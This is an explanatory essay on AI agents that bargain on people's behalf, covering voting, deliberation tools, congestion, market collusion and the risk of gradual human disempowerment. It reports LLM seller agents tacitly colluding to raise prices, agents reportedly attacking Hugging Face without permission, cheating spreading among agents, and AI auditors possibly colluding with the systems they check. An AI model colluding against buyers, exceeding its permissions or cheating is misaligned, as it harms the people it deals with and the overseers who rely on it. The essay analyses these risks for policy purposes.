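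Animals can never bargain for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that past moral progress owed much to groups that protested and went on strike on their own behalf, but that people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day and chickens will never be able to organise. In Ann and Ben's deal, the animals benefit only as much as Ben cares about them, and the figures don't include what the deal is worth to the animals.

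Chickens could be given an AI representative, but someone would have to tell it what the chickens want. A farmer would say that the chickens are content with a slightly bigger cage, and an animal rights group would say that they want no farms. Research on which conditions hens choose and which make them ill could narrow the disagreement, but it wouldn't settle whether a short, comfortable life is better for a hen than never existing.

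Future people are even harder to represent. Nobody can observe their choices, and they can't dismiss a representative who serves them badly. Some decisions also affect who will exist at all, and people who never come to exist can't object. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider digital minds, which developers might design never to complain and to enjoy serving others. This might be wrong even though every one of them would agree to the arrangement if asked.

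All these parties also lack money, so a representative with nothing else to offer would lose every negotiation. Its bargaining power would depend on the legal rights its clients started with. If the law forbade cages below a certain size unless the hens' trustee agreed, farmers would have to negotiate with the trustee. But the trustee could then accept money to allow smaller cages, and the hens couldn't tell whether the price was too low or whether the trustee had spent the money on its own offices.

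It would be safer to make the basic protections impossible to sell and let the trustee bargain only for improvements. A guardian could then negotiate for cleaner air around a child's school but could never accept money in exchange for dirtier air. This rule would block some good deals, but a careless or corrupt trustee could do much less harm, which matters more when the people or animals concerned can't find out what happened.

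### Equal votes and Arrow's theorem

Krier's voting mode deals with differences in wealth directly, but it can leave out how much people care. If 60 people in a town of 100 would slightly prefer the church bells to stop, a simple vote would stop them, even if the bells are central to the faith of the other 40.

AI representatives could improve on this without bringing money back. Everyone might get ten votes to spread over the town's next ten decisions. If the 60 each spend one vote on the bells and the 40 each spend five, the bells win by 200 to 60, and the 60 have more votes left for decisions they care about. Legislators make similar deals when they trade support on one bill for support on another. American law already treats such trades differently from purchases. When a federal appeals court ruled that the vote-swapping websites were legal, it specified that the swaps must be honest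 and "without money changing hands".

Stored votes help a minority with strong feelings, whatever those feelings are, so the ten hostile households could use them too. People could also hoard their votes, or pretend to care about one issue so that opponents waste votes on it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow raised a deeper worry about voting. Suppose three neighbours are choosing between a garden, a playground and a car park. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers the playground, then the car park, then the garden. The third prefers the car park, then the garden, then the playground. Two of the three prefer the garden to the playground, two prefer the playground to the car park, and two prefer the car park to the garden, so whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another.

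Arrow asked whether a better rule could turn people's rankings into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists the conditions he set:

- The result is always an ordering of the options, never a cycle.
- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- No single person's strict preferences always decide the group's.
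- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when a group of two or more people has at least three options, no rule meets all five.

A voting rule can work well if it gives up one of the theorem's conditions, and the theorem doesn't show that every outcome is unfair. For example, suppose the neighbours are voting on the bar's closing time, and each has a favourite hour and likes other hours less the further they are from it. Majority voting then doesn't go in circles, because the favourite hour of the person whose preference is in the middle beats every other hour.

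Bargaining doesn't meet all five of Arrow's conditions either. A rule that lets a group move from one option to another only when everybody agrees never leads the group in circles, and it respects unanimous preferences. But it doesn't rank options that people disagree about, so the fallback stays in place. Nash's solution ranks the options by the product of the parties' gains, but it uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order, and its comparison of two agreements depends on a third outcome, the fallback. It would therefore be unfair to reject either bargaining or voting for failing Arrow's test. A society may reasonably use both, for example by voting on church bells and bargaining over parking.

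### Talking instead of trading

Unlike voting and bargaining, which take people's values as they are, deliberation gives people a chance to change them. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that the group might share, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to hold a simulated election among the drafts. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the language model revises it.

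In tests with thousands of people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The simulated election is a voting rule, so Arrow's theorem applies to it too. But members can reject the draft it picks, and discussion may reveal a scale on which they can compare the options, as with the bar's closing time. Still, it is much easier to agree on a statement than on who has to live with the noise.

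Two papers from 2026 replace the people with AI agents. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to negotiate with a copy of itself over 1,100 invented dilemmas. The two copies had opposing outlooks, such as strict obedience to protocol and willingness to improvise. Another model checked whether they had agreed and scored the result on how well it promoted "collective agency", a mixture of knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.

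During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. An AI judge then compared the trained model's resolutions of 100 new dilemmas with the original model's. It preferred the trained model's in 63% of the cases where its verdict didn't depend on the order of the two resolutions.

A higher rate of agreement may not benefit the principals. Training gave every failed negotiation a score of zero, so the agents learned to avoid deadlock, but a person with a sacred value may need a representative who will accept deadlock. The rest of the score rewarded collective agency, which may not be what either side wanted. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise, and no people judged the results.

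One of their examples shows the danger. A client tells a therapist about an old crime for which an innocent person is in prison. One agent represents confidentiality and the other justice. They agree that the therapist should guide the client towards confessing voluntarily, and they claim that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But it doesn't ensure this if the client refuses, which is when the two values conflict.

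*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) describes 600 debates between pairs of agents over how a hospital should divide beds, ventilators, drugs and nursing time among eight patients. One agent in each pair followed an ethical theory. In half of the debates, its opponent had instructions to favour certain groups over patients with greater medical need. After three rounds, each agent submitted its final allocation.

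The paper argues that fairness can emerge from such debates even when neither agent is fair alone, but its figures are less encouraging. One measure is the share of the resources needed by the worst-off patient that the patient received in any amount. When the ethical agent followed the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst off, the two agents' final allocations were still far apart on this measure, averaging 0.593 for the ethical agent and 0.061 for the biased one. The ethical agent scored higher, at 0.668, against an ordinary opponent.

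Chaki and colleagues attribute the failure to agree to Arrow's theorem, but that theorem is about rules that must handle every possible set of rankings. It doesn't imply that two agents can't agree on a fair way to divide care among eight patients. A simpler explanation is that one agent had instructions to be unfair, and three rounds of argument didn't override them. A hospital could avoid that dispute by ruling out race and income as grounds for treatment before the agents start talking.

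## What happens to society when everyone bargains through AI

If a job seeker has an AI representative write 300 tailored applications in one evening, she improves her chances and hardly anybody notices. If every job seeker does the same, employers get more applications than they can read, and she may end up worse off. *The Coasean Singularity?* calls this congestion. It is an externality because each extra application takes up the employer's time and the sender doesn't compensate the employer for it. AI representatives would create congestion by making communication easier, which is also how Krier expects them to fix other externalities.

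### When asking costs nothing

When applications take less effort to write, employers also learn less from them about who is serious. Suppose a tailored application takes an evening's work, which most people would value at about $60. Twenty suitable people each see a 5% chance of getting a job that is worth $5,000 to them, so applying is worth $250 and they apply. Another 980 people see a one-in-a-thousand chance, worth $5, and don't apply. The employer spends $5 on reading each application, or $100 in all. Once an AI can write the application for ten cents, all 1,000 people apply. Reading everything now costs the employer $5,000, and it can no longer assume that each applicant thought the job was worth an evening's work.

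A commenter on Krier's essay pointed out that some transaction costs are useful because people who overcome them reveal something about what they want or can do.

Governments may have the same trouble. In ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State*, host Jordan Schneider says he filed one freedom-of-information request in seven years, then five in two weeks. His guest Luukas Ilves, who used to run the Estonian government's technology, wants to redesign public services around AI agents instead of adding red tape to keep the requests out.

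Bargaining can become congested. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to hold many negotiations at once and to start them early, for example by discussing summer rentals a year and a half ahead. If a hundred tenants each negotiate with a hundred landlords, at least 9,900 of the 10,000 negotiations must fail. A landlord then learns little from an offer, because the tenant's representative has made 99 others.

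One remedy is to charge a fee for each request. *The Coasean Singularity?* suggests that social media sites could charge people for each post, and describes a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI agents for reading their pages. In the job example, any application fee between $5 and $250 would keep out the 980 applicants and let in the twenty. But a $60 fee is harder on someone who is out of work than on someone with savings, while an evening's effort burdens them more equally.

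Rationing avoids that problem. The American Economic Association has long let new economists send a special signal of interest to two employers, and because everybody gets only two, a signal is evidence of real interest. A similar limit on AI representatives would require a way to stop one person from registering as many, as would Krier's equal votes. Shahidi and colleagues discuss digital identity cards and a system that recognises people by their irises.

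AI might also allow a better kind of market, based on a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each applicant ranks the jobs, and each employer ranks the applicants. A computer sends every applicant to her first choice. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have received so far and reject the others, who go to their next choice, until nobody moves. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to their matches, and applicants gain nothing by misreporting their rankings. People can't rank thousands of jobs, but Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could do it for them. That may work for a short list of similar jobs, but the 61% agreement in Anthropic's book swap is a reason for caution about longer lists. Employers would also still have to assess all the applicants.

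Employers will probably use AI to read job applications. Baronchelli describes an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which AI assistants chose between comparable products or academic papers. The assistants preferred descriptions written by language models, and did so more strongly than human judges. If this carries over to job applications, people who write their own will lose out to people who use AI. Krier argued that people with weak representatives would still be better off than if nobody had one. But people with no representative may be worse off, because other people's use of AI can make their own words count for less.

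### Prices that rise without an agreement

Sellers sometimes keep prices high without discussing it, because each expects that if it cuts its prices, the others will too. Economists call this tacit collusion.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested it in a simulated market with four sellers, each run by a language model. A unit cost 1.00 to make, and the products were similar but not identical. The sellers set their prices simultaneously in each of 200 rounds. Each could see everyone's recent prices, its own sales and profits, and a short note it had written to itself. The sellers couldn't communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation.

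If each of the four sellers maximized its own profit in a single round, each would charge 1.33 and earn 0.08. In a cartel, each would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20. A seller who cut to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would earn 0.34 that round, but if the others then went back to 1.33 for good, it would earn only 0.08 in every later round. On these figures, the cut pays only if the seller values profit in the next round at less than about 54% of the same profit now. Patient sellers can therefore keep prices high without any agreement.

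| Who sets the prices | Average price | Share of the cartel's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini models | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek models | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT models | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers made less profit than they would have under competition because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Those who still bought paid more than a cartel would have charged.

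Real markets will contain several models, but mixing them may not keep prices down. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed and single-model markets. Prices were low in the market with one of each model, and Lee calls it significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. But after correction for the seven mixtures tested, a difference that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Lee also used each company's cheapest model, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum, so the figures may not apply to the models that large companies would choose.

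*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results about differences between sellers. Two patient agents built on the DeepSeek-R1 model charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Adding patient agents raised the markup at first, to 36% with three, but it then fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. But Lee's four Claude sellers charged about 44% more than the competitive price, so a regulator can't assume that four competitors are enough.

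The way a company sets up its pricing agent also affects whether prices stay high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods. The cheapest seller takes every customer, so competition should push the price down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and named one price per round kept prices high. Agents that saw only a summary, and chose a spread of prices every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards the competitive price when they faced copies of themselves. An inspector who looked only at the model and its prompt could therefore miss what keeps prices high.

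Evidence from real markets predates language models. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not after only one did.

Competition law generally requires proof of an agreement, and here there is none. Punishing whichever firm raised the price wouldn't work well either. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini opened and settled at the highest prices, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging slightly less. Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. Keppo and colleagues found that it affected GPT-5-mini, while Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

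In Krier's proposal, households would be sellers too. Suppose a truck can use any of four parallel streets, and its fumes do $1 of harm on whichever one it takes. Competition among the streets would keep the fee near $1, but if their AI representatives learned not to undercut one another, it might rise to $3. A delivery worth $2 to the customer would then not happen, although it would do only $1 of harm. A few large delivery companies could also learn not to outbid one another, which would keep the fee close to the harm and leave residents almost none of the surplus. The experiments all involved ordinary products, so this is a guess about a different market, but the incentives are the same.

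Buyers' representatives could check every seller, but that helps only if one of them is cheaper. *The Coasean Singularity?* notes that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences, but it largely didn't. When products differ, easier search can even raise prices, because buyers find what suits them best and become less willing to accept a substitute.

### Customs nobody chose

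Agents that deal with one another also develop habits, such as standard terms and shared ideas about what counts as a serious offer. Baronchelli starts from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in *Leviathan* that a representative acting within its authority binds the person it represents. On that view, the principal who authorised an AI representative is the author of every deal it makes. But nobody authorised the habits that form over thousands of deals.

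*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), which Baronchelli worked on, describes a naming game in which language models met in pairs and each earned a reward if it picked the same name as its partner. Whole populations settled on one name without being told to. When the choice was any letter of the alphabet, the models favoured A from the start, so the result was predictable. But Baronchelli reports that a population could also develop a strong preference for a name that no agent preferred when tested alone.

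A small difference in how agents react to failure could produce this. Suppose agents with no experience choose X and Y equally often. After a mismatch, agents that said Y switch 60% of the time and agents that said X switch 50% of the time. Every hundred mismatches then move 60 agents to X and 50 to Y, so the population drifts toward X. Testing new agents one at a time wouldn't reveal this difference, because they haven't yet had a mismatch.

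A naming game is harmless because any name works if everyone uses it, but customs in bargaining can favour one side. If landlords' representatives came to treat any question about damp as a sign of a difficult tenant, without any landlord telling them to, tenants' representatives would learn to stop asking, and people with bad lungs would suffer most. A regulator would have to test whole populations of representatives that had dealt with one another for some time to catch this.

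Automated behavior can also escalate quickly. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers used programs that set their prices based on each other's, and the price of a textbook on fly biology rose to about $23.7 million. Nobody was likely to buy the book at that price, but the "flash crash" of May 2010 was more serious because real trades went through as American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Baronchelli warns that the danger grows when participants all react in the same way, as representatives built on a few similar models might.

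### How consent could lose its force

In the pessimistic case, these effects combine with the inequalities between representatives. People and companies with strong representatives gain more from each deal and use their gains to do better in the next one. The owners of the strongest systems then shape the rules for everyone's deals. As the deals multiply, people stop understanding them and approve whatever their representatives recommend, until their approval no longer limits what anyone can do to them.

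The claim about compounding is partly arithmetic. The relative gap between two parties widens only when they divide the gains more unequally than the wealth they already have. Suppose a landlord starts with 60 units of wealth and a tenant with 40, and they share a surplus of 10 each year. If they split it equally, they have 110 and 90 after ten years, and the landlord's lead shrinks from 50% to 22%. If the landlord takes three-quarters each year, they have 135 and 65, so the landlord has more than twice as much as the tenant.

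By this test, a poor household could bargain badly with a billionaire and still narrow the relative gap between them. But a company can make the same lopsided deal with ten million households. If each deal yields a dollar of surplus and the company takes three-quarters, it collects $7.5 million while each household gets 25 cents. Experiments have shown that stronger models get more from individual deals, and theory suggests that patient, wealthy parties do too. These advantages might build up over decades, but that is still conjecture, and taxes, competition or cheaper models could prevent it.

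There is also some evidence that the owners of AI systems can shape the terms of trade. Von Thun (2026) points out in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that Google, Meta and Microsoft already build their AI agents into products people use every day, such as Android phones, WhatsApp and Office. He expects agents to be harder to leave than chatbots, partly because they work through users' bank, email and calendar accounts. A company that controlled such a gateway could charge excessive commissions or impose unfair terms. Von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and his article argues for this view without measuring the effects. He accepts that competition between agents is currently fierce.

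Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent supplied by a platform to the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. The agent is convenient and suits the platform well, but the customer can't use it elsewhere. Platforms may also block agents that people bring with them. Baronchelli thinks this could produce several private rulers, each governing its own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. Platforms already have the power to exclude agents, but it isn't yet clear whether a few companies will write the rules of most bargaining.

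People's loss of understanding has the most familiar precedent, since few people read the contracts they accept online. In Project Deal, people with the weaker model didn't notice that they were doing worse. Social Europe's *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* argues that each decision to hand a task to an agent can be sensible, while together these decisions leave people with formal authority but little real control. AI could also improve people's understanding. A representative that reads the whole lease could tell a tenant that she would have to pay for the boiler, leaving her better informed than she is now, provided that she asks and it answers honestly.

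The last step is the most speculative and would do the most harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they needed people to work, spend, pay taxes and cooperate. AI that takes over these roles would weaken people's influence even if nobody planned it. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their profits to shape the law.

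Suppose a worker's output is worth 100 to a firm and she would have 40 to live on without the job. An equal split of the surplus gives her a wage of 70. If an AI system can do the same work for 45, the firm won't pay her more than that, however good her representative is. If the AI's price falls to 30, she and the firm have nothing to negotiate, because the firm loses nothing if she refuses to work.

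She would still have bargaining power as the factory's neighbour. If the law says the factory needs her consent to emit smoke, that consent is valuable even if nobody needs her work. Legal rights could therefore preserve people's bargaining power after their labour has lost its market value, provided that governments that no longer depend on people still enforce those rights.

Kulveit and colleagues rely on theory and history, because nobody can yet observe a state that doesn't need its people. The nearest comparison is probably a state that is funded by oil and hardly needs to tax its citizens. Political scientists disagree about how much oil makes governments less accountable. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens.

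### Bargains with a ruler

Private parties can usually rely on courts, escrow or reputation to enforce a promise. Krier discusses an objection from the economist Daron Acemoglu about people who control the courts.

The Coase theorem seems to apply to politics too. Suppose a ruler's monopoly on imports earns the ruler 30 and costs the citizens 100. If the citizens paid the ruler 65 to end it, both sides would gain 35. Under a "political Coase theorem", societies would end wasteful policies through such deals, whoever holds power.

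Acemoglu's objection, as Krier reports it, is that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. Suppose citizens offer to pay a ruler to give up a monopoly. If they pay first, the ruler can keep both the money and the monopoly. If the ruler opens the market first, the citizens may grow richer and stronger and then refuse to pay. No court above the ruler can enforce the contract, so the monopoly stays, although everyone knows a better arrangement exists. The problem remains even if negotiation is free and nobody has private information.

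AI representatives could write this deal in a second, but they couldn't enforce it. Locking the 65 in an automatic escrow account would protect the citizens' money until the market opened, unless the ruler seized the data centre by force. Even then, the ruler could restore the monopoly a year later. Yearly payments might help, because a ruler who cheated would lose the next one. But a ruler who expected to lose power soon would care little about next year's payment.

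Krier calls this a tricky challenge and offers two countermeasures. Public records of what people own and what they have agreed would make theft more visible and so more politically damaging. AI systems could also audit spending, look for signs of corruption and watch for regulators who serve the industries they oversee.

Visibility helps when somebody can act on it. Voters can punish a minister who takes a bribe, but people living under a dictator may know exactly who stole their land and be unable to do anything about it. The dictator could even use a system's detailed records of what each citizen values, and what each would accept to give it up, to work out who would be cheap to buy off and who would resist.

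### Harm too large for a price

Krier relies on the state rather than bargaining to deal with catastrophic dangers, such as a man-made pandemic or a future discovery that made nuclear weapons easy to build. He writes that someone who intends to release a pathogen is "not a market participant to be bargained with".

Prices also fail when nobody means any harm. Suppose a laboratory's experiment has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. If we value each life at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 billion. But if the laboratory owns only $50 million, it can't pay more than that, so its own expected cost is $5,000. It would go ahead for a gain of $6,000. Insurance wouldn't solve this, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion in damages.

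The state could demand the $1 billion in advance, but money can't compensate the dead, and those at risk might include most of the world. Requiring consent from everyone at risk would give each of them a veto. Paying people not to develop such weapons would be worse, because that would reward anyone who came close to building one. They could demand money to stop, like the bar threatening to play music to an empty room, but with millions of lives at stake.

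A ban is better than a price when the worst outcome would cost more than anyone could pay, or when the harm can't be undone. Diesel fumes on one street can mostly be priced, although a fatal asthma attack can't be undone. A dam above a town or a chemical plant beside a school is harder to classify. Somebody has to decide which dangers are too large for bargaining, and the companies that profit from a danger have an incentive to argue that it is small enough.

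### Who checks the state

Krier wants a smaller state, which he calls a "framework guarantor", to make these decisions, protect rights and enforce contracts. AI would run more of the state's work and audit it for abuse.

The audits are supposed to stop powerful people from capturing the state, but they work only if the state hasn't already been captured. Someone has to choose the auditing system, let it see the accounts and publish what it finds. Then a court, a parliament or the voters must be able to remove the officials responsible. A government that controls all of these could ignore even a very good audit.

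Every constitution has this circularity, and constitutions can still work. Courts restrain the governments that pay their judges, and this works tolerably well where judges, politicians and voters each have some power that the others can't easily take away. AI audits could strengthen such a balance where it already exists, but they are much less likely to create one. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's power will decline gradually, countries should set up these checks early, while voters and officials can still insist on them.

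Automating the state could weaken the balance of power by removing people who can resist the government. Governments need police officers, tax inspectors and clerks to carry out their orders, and some of them refuse illegal orders or report them to journalists. If software carried out every order, a government would have fewer people to persuade. Krier's leaner state would save money partly by doing without these workers. Its software would therefore need firm limits that no single minister could change, and its most dangerous powers should still require the consent of several people.

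AI auditors might also collude with the systems they are supposed to check. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents organised themselves to attack the AI company Hugging Face without permission. Those agents all belonged to one developer, though, and did not represent rival principals. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* describes a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents in which cheating spread without human intervention, but so did efforts to expose it.

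Several auditors with opposing interests would be safer than one. The governing party, the opposition, the courts and the press could each run their own auditing system, built on different models, with a legal right to see the same records. A provider with one bias can keep a provider with the opposite bias in check, and the same may be true of auditors. But each auditor would need its own money and computing power, which the government must not be able to cut off.

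Baronchelli also prefers to divide power among institutions instead of looking for a single sovereign. His test is whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced together can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Today the tenant with bad lungs would have no one to reach. Her landlord broke no rule, her representative did its best, and no provider designed the custom that stopped her from asking about the damp, so a court would find nobody who had wronged her. She would need a regulator that could change the custom, for example by requiring every landlord's representative to disclose damp before discussing the rent.
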